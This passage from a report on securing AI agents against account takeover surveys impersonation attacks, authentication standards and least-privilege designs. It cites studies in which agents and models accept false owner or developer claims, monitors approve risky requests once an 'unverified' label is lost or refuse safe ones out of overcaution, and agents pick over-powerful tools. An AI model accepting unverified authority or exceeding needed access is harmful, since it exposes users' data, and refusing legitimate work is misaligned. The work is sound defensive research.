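Several researchers had tried to pose as the owner and failed before one succeeded, so the case doesn't show how often the trick works. But an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's fixed ID into the agent's standing instructions so the agent can check it in every channel. They add that this is harder for an agent that works across many services, some of which may lack an ID as dependable as Discord's.

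### Tests that a model sets itself

Sometimes a model has nothing to check a claim against. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2 that the user had helped to develop them. All five refused to accept this on the user's word. The researchers then asked the models to devise questions that would tell a real developer from an ordinary user.

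Claude declined to set a test because it had no way to check the answers. ChatGPT asked some questions but maintained that good answers would show knowledge, not establish identity. The other three set a test, judged the answers convincing and accepted the user as a developer. Qwen also welcomed the user back. The researchers had prepared the answers from public documentation and general engineering knowledge.

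Some of the questions were about inside information, such as the name of an undisclosed dataset. The models had no record of the right answers, so a made-up answer could pass if it was given confidently. Harder questions wouldn't have helped, because the same model chose the questions, marked the answers and decided who the user was.

When the researchers asked Qwen and Mistral whether the new status gave the user any privileges, both answered that nothing had changed. Llama started to describe hidden details of its own configuration, some of which did not match the computer it was running on, but it still refused to give out keys and other secrets.

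Abbas and Xu report no repeat runs, so the same models might reach different verdicts if tested again. They also didn't observe the models using tools, and a model's statement that it has granted no privileges is weaker evidence than a record of what it does. The claim they tested was also unusual. Someone who wants Maria's payroll files would pretend to be Maria, and her agent might have real information about her to check that claim against.

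*LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026) proposes a test of that sort. The system gives a model a profile of the user, which may include personal details or recent account activity. The model writes questions and reference answers from the profile, then judges whether the user's replies match the reference answers in meaning. This could stop a stranger who knows little about Maria, but it would be much less useful against an intruder who can search her mailbox for the answers or ask her agent for them.

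### Claims that lose their "unverified" label

Even if an agent correctly marks a claim as unverified, the warning may be lost later. Companies often split a task among several models. One might propose an action, another summarise the proposal, a third store a shortened note, and the last, called a monitor, approve or refuse the action.

*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) tested what a monitor does if the warning disappears along the way. The test used 40 requests that would be acceptable with proper authorisation and risky without it, such as giving a contractor temporary access to company data. One version of each request came with a note, marked "unverified", that another agent asserted the action was authorised. Another version stated only that the action was authorised. The table shows how often five of the eleven monitors approved the risky requests.

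| Monitor | No claim of authorisation | Claim marked "unverified" | Same claim without the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% |

The label made the first four monitors more cautious, and removing it made them approve most of the requests. It had no effect on Mistral-7B's decisions. Adding an unsupported claim of authorisation raised average approval on two collections of harmful or unsafe requests written by other researchers, from 16% to 30% on one and from 53% to 74% on the other.

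The label can be lost without an attacker removing it. When Hu had five models compress notes for storage, the models lost the warning's meaning in 36% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. Summarisers lost it in 10% to 13% of cases. Three monitors approved 5% or less of the risky requests when the label was intact, but between 57% and 81% after a claim had passed through both a summariser and a memory.

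Keeping the label also made the same three monitors more cautious about everything, and they refused between 47% and 100% of a separate set of safe requests. A better summariser kept the warning's wording 98% of the time, but two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky requests. Some of those summaries made the authorisation the main point and moved the warning to the end. Telling monitors to insist on verification worked for some models but made others refuse legitimate requests.

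Most of these monitors were small models, well behind the best now available. All were software, so the figures don't show how a human manager would react. Hu's proposed remedy, which doesn't depend on the model's quality, is to store the verification status as a separate piece of data attached to the claim, so that no model can lose it while rewriting the text.

This would help if a stranger wrote to the agent and claimed to be Maria. If an intruder wrote from her own session, the message would still be labeled "verified", because the label confirms only the login, not who is using it.

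### What developers tell their models to do

AI companies publish documents that set out how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives instructions different levels of authority. The model should obey users and developers except in specific categories of request, where it should refuse or give only a safe answer.

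Such a ranking determines which instructions take priority based on the role each message comes from, but it can't establish who is typing. An intruder's requests in Maria's session therefore have a user's authority too.

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which plays a crucial part in training Claude, according to its preface. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi raises questions about it, including some about claims of authority. Even a very strict rule on such claims would do little in Maria's session, because the intruder doesn't need to claim any authority.

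### When the owner's account may be stolen

Another experiment in *Agents of Chaos* comes closer to Maria's situation. A researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, from his own address. He claimed to be their owner, Andy, and said an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. The story was false, and both agents rejected it.

They then asked Andy's Discord account whether it was still Andy. He replied that he was, and both agents treated this as proof. But a thief who controlled the account would have given the same answer. Each agent was also reassured by the other's conclusion, although both relied on the same account. Checking Andy's fixed Discord ID wouldn't have helped either, since a thief's messages would carry the same ID.

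The agents rejected the researcher's other evidence, including a photograph. Doug objected that accepting it would let the sender decide what counted as proof. The objection is reasonable, but rejecting such evidence leaves an owner who really has lost his accounts with no way to warn his agents. Shapira and colleagues point out that agents often can't reach a trusted third party outside the services that might be compromised.

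### How behavioural authentication works

Some security systems keep checking who a user is after login by watching how they behave. In *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns*, Mattukat and Lichter (2026) describe the general method. During a training period, the system builds a profile of how a person normally uses it. It then compares activity throughout each session with that profile. If the similarity falls below a threshold, the system ends the session or asks for another proof of identity. Banks and other companies already use such systems against fraud, and some online exams use them to check that the right student is at the keyboard.

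Suppose the system scores Maria's sessions from 0 to 100, and she usually gets about 80. With a threshold of 60, a session that scores 45 would raise an alarm. Raising the threshold to 75 would catch more intruders, but it would also interrupt Maria whenever she had an unusual day.

A person's behaviour varies a good deal. Stress or hand position, for example, can change how someone types (Halim, Chekole and Zhou, 2026). A profile can adapt to slow changes, but an intruder who changes their behaviour gradually might then teach the system to accept them. *LABBA*, the same paper, replaced the fixed threshold with a language model's judgement, which raised accuracy from 99.09% to 99.46%. However, its test identified 50 people by how they blew on a phone, which is weak evidence that a system could recognise Maria from her requests to an agent.

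Typing rhythm is more relevant. *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication* (2026) describes a system that measures how long people hold down each key and how quickly they move to the next. If the rhythm looks wrong, the user has to log in again. When people typed freely, the system's equal error rate was about 10%, meaning that at the threshold where the two error rates match, it accepted about 10% of strangers and rejected the real user about 10% of the time. With a stricter threshold that let through only 5% of strangers, it rejected the real user about 16% of the time.

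An agent usually receives only the finished message, so the application would have to record the keystrokes. An intruder who pasted a request or sent it from a script would leave no typing rhythm to compare with the user's.

### Why most alarms would be false

Takeovers are rare, and this makes even a fairly accurate check hard to use. Suppose Maria's company has 1,000 employees, who each open five agent sessions a day. Over 20 working days that makes 100,000 sessions. Suppose also that intruders are behind ten of them, and that a behavioural check catches 90% of intruders' sessions but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else's. Then:

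- real alarms: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- false alarms: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, or nine in every 100,000 sessions.

A company can improve the odds by checking only the sessions where a takeover is more likely. In the intrusion that Microsoft timed, the first login came from an unmanaged device. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 sessions come from unfamiliar devices, and these include eight of the ten takeovers. The table compares checking only those 1,000 sessions with checking all 100,000. It also shows the results if the typing study's error rates applied to each session.

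| What the company checks | Takeovers caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every session, with the invented error rates | 9 of 10 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Every session, with the typing study's error rates | 9.5 of 10 | About 16,500 | 0.06% |
| Only sessions from unfamiliar devices, with the invented error rates | 7.2 of 10 | About 10 | 42% |

The last approach misses any intruder who uses Maria's own computer, as malware would.

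The burden of false alarms depends on how the company responds to them. If an analyst spends 15 minutes on each of the 1,000, the company pays for 250 hours a month to find nine intruders. If the system asks the user for a fresh proof of identity instead, the average employee faces one extra check a month, which most people would probably accept. But an intruder who had already registered their own second factor might pass that check.

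Detecting hijacked agents poses a similar problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) evaluates prompt-injection detectors when attacks are rare, and counts the alerts an analyst would receive per 1,000 sessions. Its detectors examine a session only after it has finished, which would be too late to stop a quick theft.

### Recognising people by what they ask

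An agent does have one record of its user's behaviour, the text of their requests. In *PromptPrint*, Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026) tested whether such text can identify people, using 20 opening messages from each of 1,034 ChatGPT users. Half of the messages were shorter than about 100 characters. Their best system correctly picked the author of a new message from more than 800 known users 64% of the time.

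That result is impressive for such short texts, but a company protecting Maria's account needs to know whether a particular message came from her or from a stranger. On the study's test of telling known users from strangers, the best equal error rate was 38%, compared with 50% for guessing. At a threshold that let through 1% of strangers, the same method accepted only 17% of messages from real users, so it would challenge Maria on about five out of six messages.

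The method may do better in practice than these figures suggest. Patel and colleagues compared each stranger with all the known users and kept the closest match, which makes strangers look more familiar than comparing them with Maria alone would. They also told users apart by internet address, which several people may share. A system could also combine evidence from many messages, but an intruder might send only two.

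Identification depended more on word choice than on meaning. When software completely rewrote the messages, correct identifications fell from 64% to 43%. Maria might therefore look like a stranger if she started using a writing assistant. The study didn't test whether someone could imitate a particular user, but an intruder in Maria's account would have plenty of her writing to copy.

Longer conversations may reveal more about who wrote them. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tried to match anonymous conversations to known users. Among programmers using coding agents, they correctly matched at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of known users, while wrongly matching at least one for no more than 10% of unknown users. The success rate for ordinary chatbot users was about 10%.

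The result for programmers comes from about 30 people and counts one correct match per person as a success, whereas a system guarding an account would have to judge every session. The method also compares the topics of conversations, so it may partly recognise the project someone is working on. If so, it could flag an intruder who asked for something far from Maria's usual work, but it could also flag Maria when her work changed. It would probably miss an intruder who asked a payroll clerk's agent for payroll files.

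Neither study involved a real takeover or an attempt to pass as someone else. Most agents may also lack the records needed for such a check. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that current agent frameworks don't maintain a baseline of behaviour across sessions. That finding concerns changes in the agent's own decisions, but detecting changes in the user would require similar records.

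### The cost to privacy

To recognise Maria throughout the day, her employer has to keep recording what she does. Mattukat and Lichter consider this a serious privacy concern with behavioural authentication in general. Requests to an agent can be more revealing than typing rhythm, because people may ask about their health or a dispute with their manager. Patel and colleagues warn that everyday prompts can identify users without any further action from them, and that users may not realise this.

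The profile could also identify Maria in places where she expects to be anonymous. Pham and colleagues tested services that hide users' names from AI companies, and found that tools for disguising the text made little difference to how many people they could identify. Making a system better at spotting an intruder in Maria's account will probably also make it better at recognising her in records held by others.

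## What checks outside the model could confirm the user during a session?

Behaviour is at best a weak sign that someone else is using Maria's account. A company can get stronger evidence by asking for new proof of identity partway through a session, or from events it can act on, such as a password reset. Ordinary software makes these checks at the identity provider, at the service that holds the data, or at a gateway between the agent and its tools. An intruder can't talk that software into an exception, whereas the researcher posing as Chris talked Ash into one.

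But an intruder can pass any check that relies only on things they took over with the account. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets a similar test for the approvals that agents request. Under that test, an approval protects an action only if it names exactly the action that follows and someone who controls the agent can't produce it. The paper covers a hijacked agent with an honest owner. In Maria's case, an intruder is instructing an agent that hasn't been hijacked, so an approval protects her only if control of her account isn't enough to produce it.

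### Step-up authentication

Step-up authentication requires fresh proof of identity before a sensitive action, even when the user is already logged in. If Maria logged in at 9:00 and her agent tries to export every employee's bank details at 11:00, whoever is using the session must prove they are Maria before the export can run.

1. The payroll system finds that the agent's token is valid, but company policy requires a login within the past five minutes for this export.
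2. It refuses the request and states what proof it needs. OAuth has had a standard message for this since 2023.
3. The agent's application sends whoever is using the session to the identity provider, which asks for Maria's passkey.
4. If the passkey works, the provider issues a new token that records when and how the user logged in, and the agent repeats the request.

If nobody supplies the passkey, the payroll system keeps the file, though the rest of the session usually carries on.

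A thief who has copied only Maria's session token fails at the third step. One-time codes are weaker than passkeys here because, as Kodathala and colleagues point out, a password and a code typed into the same fake login page amount to a single factor against whoever runs that page. The service also has to replace the session token once Maria uses her passkey. If it only marks her existing session as freshly verified, a thief with a copy of the old token is treated as verified too.

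### Approval on a separate device

The request for approval can also go to another device. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) sets out an OpenID standard, usually called CIBA, that lets someone use a service on one device and log in and consent on another.

The agent's application sends the identity provider something that identifies Maria, such as her email address. According to Apereo's *OpenID Connect*, a guide to an open-source login server, the server immediately returns an identifier for the request and tries to authenticate the user in the background. Typically, Maria gets a notification on her phone, unlocks the phone, and approves or refuses. The application receives a token if she approves, or an error if she refuses or doesn't answer in time.

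CIBA has been a final standard since September 2021, and people are using it. ConnectID (2026), an Australian digital identity scheme, has published its own profile of the standard, and Kodathala and colleagues report that CIBA already serves agents. South thinks it suits agents that work while the user is away, since the user can answer without having the agent open.

CIBA can also alert the user to a takeover. Suppose a thief with Maria's session token asks for the bank details while she is at lunch. Ordinary step-up would show the prompt only on the thief's screen, but CIBA sends it to Maria's phone. She sees a request she didn't make, so she can block the export and learns that someone is in her account. The thief could still phone her, pose as IT support and ask her to approve the request, much as Storm-2949 seems to have done with password resets.

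Maria may also approve more than she realises. Kodathala and colleagues note that CIBA produces a bearer token without the user's signature on the request details, and that the requesting system supplies those details. If her phone shows only "Approve payroll task?", she can't tell whether she is letting the agent read one payslip or export them all.

### Approval of one exact operation

European payment rules deal with a similar problem by requiring a customer's approval code for a remote payment to be tied to the amount and the payee. Changing either makes the code invalid. Several proposals apply this idea to everything an agent does.

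*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three parties. The agent proposes one exactly described operation, the user signs the description, and a custodian that holds the necessary password or key carries out the operation. The agent never receives a reusable credential. The reference implementation adds less than a millisecond to each call, not counting the time the user takes to decide.

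Kodathala and colleagues built a prototype called Agent Step-Up. Suppose Maria's agent wants to email a payroll file to the company's accountant.

1. A gateway on a separate computer turns the agent's request into a standard description, which includes the recipient, the file and every other detail.
2. The gateway's policy allows the request, refuses it or requires approval.
3. If it requires approval, the gateway stores the description and shows it on Maria's phone. It generates the main text from the description, and labels any explanation from the agent as untrusted.
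4. The passkey on her phone signs a digest, a short code computed from the description. Changing the recipient would produce a different digest.
5. The gateway carries out the stored operation once. If the agent returns with different details, the gateway refuses.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) is a design that uses a similar signature from the person's own device and also keeps the agent's keys in hardware so that a thief can't copy them. *I-HITL* (2026) focuses on how an approval request reaches the human, because many proposals require human approval without specifying this. If the request goes through the agent's own platform, an intruder in Maria's session may see and answer it.

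Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe a payment system designed by their company, ChainIT. In their example, a finance director called Jane lets an agent pay approved cloud suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. The agent pays a $3,800 invoice without asking her. When it proposes paying a new supplier $50,000, Jane and a second authorised person must both approve the exact payment. The system then checks again that their authority is current and issues a credential that works once and expires within minutes. If its information about their authority isn't recent enough, it gets an updated status or holds the payment. The paper gives no measurements.

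The second approver may be the most useful part for someone in Maria's position, because an intruder would also have to take over or deceive another employee. Storm-2949 took over several accounts, so an intruder could do this, but it would take more work and create another chance of being caught.

#### What the tests found

Kodathala and colleagues ran 27,108 scripted trials. When an approval didn't name the operation, an attacker could always change the details after approval, use the approval again or extend it to a new recipient. Their prototype stopped all of these attacks.

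A separate set of tests replayed 609 combinations of a user's task and an attack in which the agent lied about what it was doing. The attack succeeded 54% of the time when a simulated approver saw the agent's description, and 3% of the time when the approver compared the gateway's description with the task. The tests also used 15 language models as approvers, which caught 30% of attacks from the agent's description and 98% from the gateway's. The models refused 16% of harmless requests when given the gateway's description, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. Without the refusals caused by that text, the figure would have been about 2%.

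The phone made no measurable difference compared with a trustworthy prompt on the agent's own computer. But none of the tests compromised that computer's display, so they don't cover an intruder sitting at Maria's desk. The tests also used simulated approvers instead of people, with error rates that the researchers had assumed.

More importantly for a takeover, the tests assume that the user's phone is safe and the person holding it is honest. An intruder who has registered their own phone to Maria's account would see an accurate description of the theft and approve it. The signature might then count against Maria, because it would show that a key registered to her had approved the export.

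### Signals between services

The checks above run when the agent attempts something. OpenID's Shared Signals Framework instead lets one service alert another soon after a security event happens. The companion Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines events that affect open sessions, such as a changed credential or a revoked session. The OpenID Foundation approved final versions of both in September 2025.

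Suppose the payroll system subscribes to events from the company's identity provider, and the help desk resets Maria's password at 11:04. The provider sends the payroll system a signed message about the change. The payroll system checks the signature, finds her open sessions and applies its own policy, which might be to end the sessions, require a new login or block exports. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes CAEP as supplying signals that "cooperating services" can use to reduce access. A service that doesn't cooperate can leave the session open. The services have to cancel the agent's tokens as well as Maria's.

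If a thief quietly copies a session token, nothing may trigger a signal until someone notices. A fraudulent reset does produce an event to report, but ending every session at that point could lock Maria out while the intruder logs straight back in with the new password and phone. The payroll system would do better to restrict the account for a while after the reset, including any new sessions.

Even a signal that arrives quickly can't undo a theft. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) explains that revoking access can block future reads but can't recall information that has already reached someone else. A request the agent has already submitted may also go ahead unless the service handling it can cancel it.

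### Authority that lapses when the evidence changes

Shajari's November 2026 proposal, ACCA, recalculates what an agent may do when the evidence behind its permissions changes. The evidence must be both valid and applicable to current conditions. For example, if a trading agent passed a test in a calm market, the result is still valid after a crash, but it no longer justifies letting the agent trade freely.

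When a monitor reports a change, the system works out which evidence depended on the old conditions. It then applies the organisation's policy to set new limits, which can't exceed a ceiling set by the person or organisation the agent acts for. If the limits change, a version number called the authority epoch changes too. Each approved action carries the epoch in which it was approved, and a gateway refuses the action if that epoch is out of date when the agent tries to act.

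The prototype works with a simulated broker. In normal market conditions, its agent could place live orders of up to $10,000. When the market entered conditions that the evidence didn't cover, the agent lost its authority to trade live, its limit fell to $1,000 and its orders needed human approval. It regained its authority when the market returned to normal. In another test, the gateway stopped an order approved under an old epoch from reaching the broker. Changing a dashboard's colour theme, which was irrelevant, had no effect.

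The result depends on the policy as well as the evidence. Given the same facts, a cautious policy ended live trading, while a more tolerant one allowed live orders up to $5,000. Recalculating the agent's authority took about 3.6 microseconds, but that measurement used a different test configuration and left out network and database delays.

A company could, in principle, treat the history of Maria's second factor as evidence too. If someone replaced her phone, the company would have less reason to believe the next login was hers, and the policy could stop her agent from exporting files until someone confirmed the change. Shajari didn't test this, and the evaluation assumes logins are sound and excludes stolen credentials and impersonation. The system also can't respond to a change nobody has observed. Shajari warns that attackers might trigger false alarms to reduce an agent's authority,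 so someone might disable Maria's agent by repeatedly requesting resets in her name.

### How the checks fare in a takeover

The table compares the checks in three situations. In the second, the intruder has registered their own phone in place of Maria's. In the third, they are using her unlocked laptop while she is away from her desk.

| Check | Status | Stolen session token | Replaced second factor | Unlocked laptop |
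|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-up authentication | Standard, in use | Stops an intruder who lacks the passkey | Intruder passes | Works if it requires Maria's fingerprint or a PIN the intruder doesn't know |
| CIBA | Standard, in use | Maria can refuse on her phone | Request goes to the intruder | Works if Maria has her phone with her |
| Shared Signals and CAEP | Final standards | Little help until someone notices | Can report the change so that services restrict the account | Usually nothing to report |
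| Operation-bound approval | Used in payments; prototypes and paper designs for agents | As CIBA, and the approval can't cover another action | Intruder approves the theft | As CIBA |
| ACCA | Prototype, untested on takeovers | Little help until someone notices | Could reduce the agent's access | Little help until someone notices |

A fresh check helps only if it depends on something the intruder didn't obtain in the takeover. The three checks that ask for proof work well against a stolen session token because Maria still has the passkey. They fail once the intruder has replaced her second factor, however strong the cryptography is. At that point the most useful fact is the recent change, which the other two checks could take into account.

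Counting authentication factors can mislead. Kodathala and colleagues argue that a factor's independence depends on where it is and who can use it. For example, a passkey that unlocks with Maria's laptop PIN adds little protection against a colleague who has watched her type the PIN.

### Account recovery and waiting periods

If the help desk will register a new phone after a persuasive call, every approval from that phone is only as trustworthy as the call. Kodathala and colleagues found a version of this problem when they checked their prototype with Tamarin, a program that searches security protocols for possible attacks. The main guarantees held as long as nobody but the rightful device holder could register a user's first passkey. Without that assumption, an attacker could register first and approve their own requests. The prototype therefore requires a one-time code, sent through a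 separate channel, before anyone can register a first passkey.

Replacing a passkey needs at least as much care. The company could ask for a second passkey that Maria keeps at home, or have a manager who knows her confirm the request in person. Questions are a poor substitute if an attacker could find the answers in her mailbox.

A waiting period gives the real user time to object. For example, the company could block payroll exports for 24 hours after anyone replaces a second factor, and send a warning to the old phone. Singapore's central bank and banking association announced similar measures in January 2022. Banks had to wait at least 12 hours before activating a new software token on a customer's phone, and notify customers at their existing number or email address when someone asked to change those details.

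The delay needs to come with a warning, because an intruder who registers a second factor days before using the account, as some seem to have done, can wait it out. The warning also has to reach Maria, and an intruder may have removed her contact details from the account, as Storm-2949 did to its victims, or may delete the message from her mailbox before she sees it. The company should use the contact details it held before the change, and perhaps tell her manager too.

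Waiting periods also delay legitimate users. If Maria breaks her phone the day before payday, a colleague may have to run the payroll while she waits.

### Interruptions and approval fatigue

The more often a company asks for approval, the less attention each request is likely to get. South warns that users may face thousands of requests as agents spread and may start approving them by reflex.

On ordinary test tasks, the prototype by Kodathala and colleagues requested approval an average of 0.75 times per task. At that rate, if Maria gave her agent 20 tasks a day, she would get 15 requests a day, or 300 in a month of 20 working days. She would have to notice a request from an intruder among them.

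The researchers also simulated an approver who became more likely to approve with each request. Attacks succeeded 35% of the time when the system asked about everything, 62% when it asked about nothing, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. In that last case, most of the successful attacks used actions that the system no longer checked. The researchers assumed the level of fatigue, so these figures don't predict how people would behave. They do illustrate why asking less often helps only if the system still asks about the dangerous actions.

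An attacker can also send repeated requests and hope that the user gives in. The prototype allowed only one pending request per session and locked out the requester after three refusals, but these attacks succeeded against a simulated approver 45% to 60% of the time.

Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval while its conditions still hold, and grouping related operations into one request. This would interrupt Maria less often, but make each decision more important. When Kodathala and colleagues offered an option to allow similar actions, attempts to extend an approval to a new recipient fell from 20% to zero with a fairly attentive simulated approver. With a careless approver, they rose from 30% to 70%, because one hasty approval also covered later actions. If approvals are reused, someone who steals Maria's session on Wednesday may also inherit what she approved in it on Tuesday.

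### What an approval can confirm

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that approval gates conflate whether an action follows the rules, such as staying within a budget, with whether the user wanted it. Software can check compliance with the rules beforehand and confirm it afterwards, but it can only estimate what the user wanted, because nobody can observe the user's intent and later feedback may only show what the user was willing to tolerate. Bhatia and Neuman therefore want systems to report the two results separately and to require more confidence before actions that are hard to undo.

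In a takeover, the gate couldn't detect the intruder even with a perfect estimate of intent, because the person at the keyboard really does want the payroll file. A company would need to check that person's identity separately.

### Blocked users and long tasks

Stopping an action can also harm the person the check is meant to protect. In Bhatia and Neuman's example, an agent pays a holding deposit on a flat, and then the letting agency's agent demands the tenant's complete bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor stops the process. The tenant's data is safe, but the tenant loses the deposit and gets only a generic error message. A person dealing with the agency could have negotiated, or decided to hand over the documents to save the deposit.

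Bhatia and Neuman propose that when stopping a task would cause an irreversible loss, the system should first show the user what it has completed, what is pending and what it can't undo, then let the user choose which loss to accept. This is a sensible answer to an overcautious monitor, but it assumes that the system knows who the user is. If the company suspects a takeover, a choice offered in Maria's current session may go to the intruder. The company would have to reach her another way, or ask a colleague with the authority to decide.

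The user may also be asleep when her agent needs confirmation. Suppose Maria starts a pension reconciliation at 5 p.m. and goes home, and at 11 p.m. her agent needs to send a file to the pension provider. The agent can wait until morning, or the system can wake her with a request on her phone. South adds that the original token may expire before a long task finishes, so the application also needs a safe way to renew the agent's access.

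Maria could instead approve sending that one file to that one recipient before she leaves, with the approval expiring at midnight. An intruder who took over her session at 8 p.m. couldn't use this approval to send the file elsewhere. But if the company discovered the takeover at 10 p.m., it would have to cancel the approval as well as the session, or the agent might still send the file at 11. If the agent had already submitted the request and received no reply, cancelling the approval wouldn't show whether the file had been sent. Zhou and Zhang advise keeping a record of such requests and checking with the receiving service what happened before anyone tries again.

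## Can narrower access and better records limit the damage?

Approvals help only if the right person answers them, and security signals only if something triggers them. If an intruder in Maria's account gets past both, the damage depends on how much her agent can do. The company's chance of repairing that damage depends on how well it can work out what the agent did.

The usual way to limit an agent is least privilege, which means giving an account or agent only the access its task needs. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, say that organisations rarely achieve it. They cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed over 30% of the time. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common frameworks for building agents, found that the frameworks control which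 tools an agent has but don't by default check whether each use of a tool is authorised.

Zhou and Zhang sort recent research by the job each system does: turning a task into a set of permissions, tying the permissions to whoever holds them, checking each action, or controlling where data goes afterwards. A restriction can be lost between one job and the next. In their example, a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice, but the system issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service would find the credential valid and deliver the summary to anyone.

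### Credentials for one task

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks*, built a website and an authorisation server that gives agents short-lived keys. The user asks the server for a key and states how far they trust the agent. In the example settings, a highly trusted agent can work for two hours before it must authenticate again, and the least trusted agent for five minutes. The server gives each agent its key only once. The agent then proves to the website that it holds the key without sending it, and can see only the data the user chooses to share.

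A stolen copy of the five-minute key would soon be useless, although the intruders who robbed the law firm began taking files in less than five minutes. An intruder in Maria's account can more easily ask for a new key, since the user starts the process.

Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends keeping an agent's identity permanent but making any extra access temporary. The agent normally has a minimal role, gets more access for one task and loses it when the task ends. Microsoft says this tends to go wrong when a team gives an agent read-only access and then wants it to fix the problems it finds. Someone grants the agent a broad role so the work can proceed, and never narrows it.

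Ordinary permissions are also too broad for many tasks. If someone asks an agent to move a quarter of their bank balance to another account, no fixed permission can express that limit. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes using the request as the authorisation. The bank would allow only the transfer that the request implies, and the agent would keep no permission afterwards.

The access an agent needs also depends on how it carries out the task. Zhou and Zhang compare an agent that processes approved records locally with one that fetches a larger dataset and sends it to an outside service. The second plan may require every permission it uses, even if the task could be done with less access. Maria's agent, for instance, doesn't have to open the pension records to find a filing deadline if the deadline is in her calendar.

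### Permissions that can only shrink

An agent may hand parts of a job to other agents, called sub-agents. Otsuka and colleagues say that each handover must narrow the permitted actions, but no standard now in use can verify a chain of several handovers.

Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026), in *CAPMAS*, enforce this rule with macaroons, a type of token that anyone can restrict further but nobody can loosen. Suppose Maria asks her agent for a colleague's salary, and the request passes through two more agents. The token carries a list of restrictions and a signature, which changes each time an agent adds to the list:

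```
s0 = H(secret, "request 123")
s1 = H(s0, "payroll only")
s2 = H(s1, "read only")
```

H is a keyed hash, a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Only the company's identity server knows the secret. The first agent receives s0, adds "payroll only" and passes on s1. The second adds "read only" and passes on s2. The last agent can't delete "read only" from the list, because the matching signature would then be s1, which it can't work out from s2. When the payroll system receives the token, the identity server recalculates the chain from the secret and checks the result.

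This prevents permissions from growing beyond the first set. The identity server chooses that set by comparing the meaning of Maria's request with descriptions of the available permissions, then picking the closest few that she holds. In tests with more than 3,100 functions to choose from, it picked exactly the right set about 90% of the time. Compared with passing on everything the user can do, it removed 99.5% of the unnecessary permissions.

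Veski and colleagues treat users as possible attackers, which is unusual in this research. Their system, CAPMAS, keeps dishonest users within their own permissions by letting an action use only permissions that everyone in the chain holds. This rule would fix the problem with the finance department's shared agent, which could open the board's papers for anyone who asked. Maria can't open those papers, so the agent couldn't open them for her or for an intruder in her account. The intruder could still get anything Maria can already open. Companies that use a shared agent to give staff summaries of documents they can't open would have to stop doing so.

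Models can also learn to give sub-agents less access. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a main agent that had to check a reported change to a land boundary and split the work among three sub-agents, one each for the satellite images, the survey measurements and the legal definition. After training, the model limited each sub-agent to the tools and files for its own part, and the team still completed the task. This is a single worked example, and a model's learned behavior is weaker protection than a token whose limits can't be loosened.

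### Separate tools and forbidden combinations

Microsoft points out that an agent connected to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository can combine data and take actions that nobody approved as a whole, even though each connection may look low-risk on its own. Microsoft recommends separate roles for reading and writing, and tools that review an agent's combined permissions.

Maria's company could go further and give her separate agents for messages, files and payroll. An intruder could still use all three, but would have to question each one separately and combine the answers by hand. Maria would have to do the same, which is presumably why companies connect one agent to everything.

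Another option is to keep the tools together and forbid certain combinations. An agent that may read confidential documents and may also send outside email can leak the documents without breaking either rule. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, addresses this by checking each action against what the agent has already done in the session. A permission has four parts: the resources *R*, the actions *A*, the classes of data *D*, and the forbidden combinations *X*. When one agent hands work to another, the new permission is:

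(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

The second agent gets only the resources, actions and data that both sets allow, and it must avoid every combination that either set forbids. Limits on cost and on irreversible actions can be lowered but not raised.

The session's history disappears when the session ends. Muruaga assumes the attacker can't work across sessions, but someone logged in as Maria could read the payroll data in one session and send it from another. They could also copy it off the screen, in which case the agent never sends anything.

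Limits can also fail when several agents share a task. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user wants one item, and the main agent asks two purchasing agents to buy it. Each is allowed to buy one, so together they can buy two. The fix is to keep a shared count and require each agent to reserve an item from it before buying. A limit on how many payroll records can leave the company would also need a shared count. Otherwise, an intruder could use up the allowance of each of Maria's agents in turn.

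### What the published tests measured

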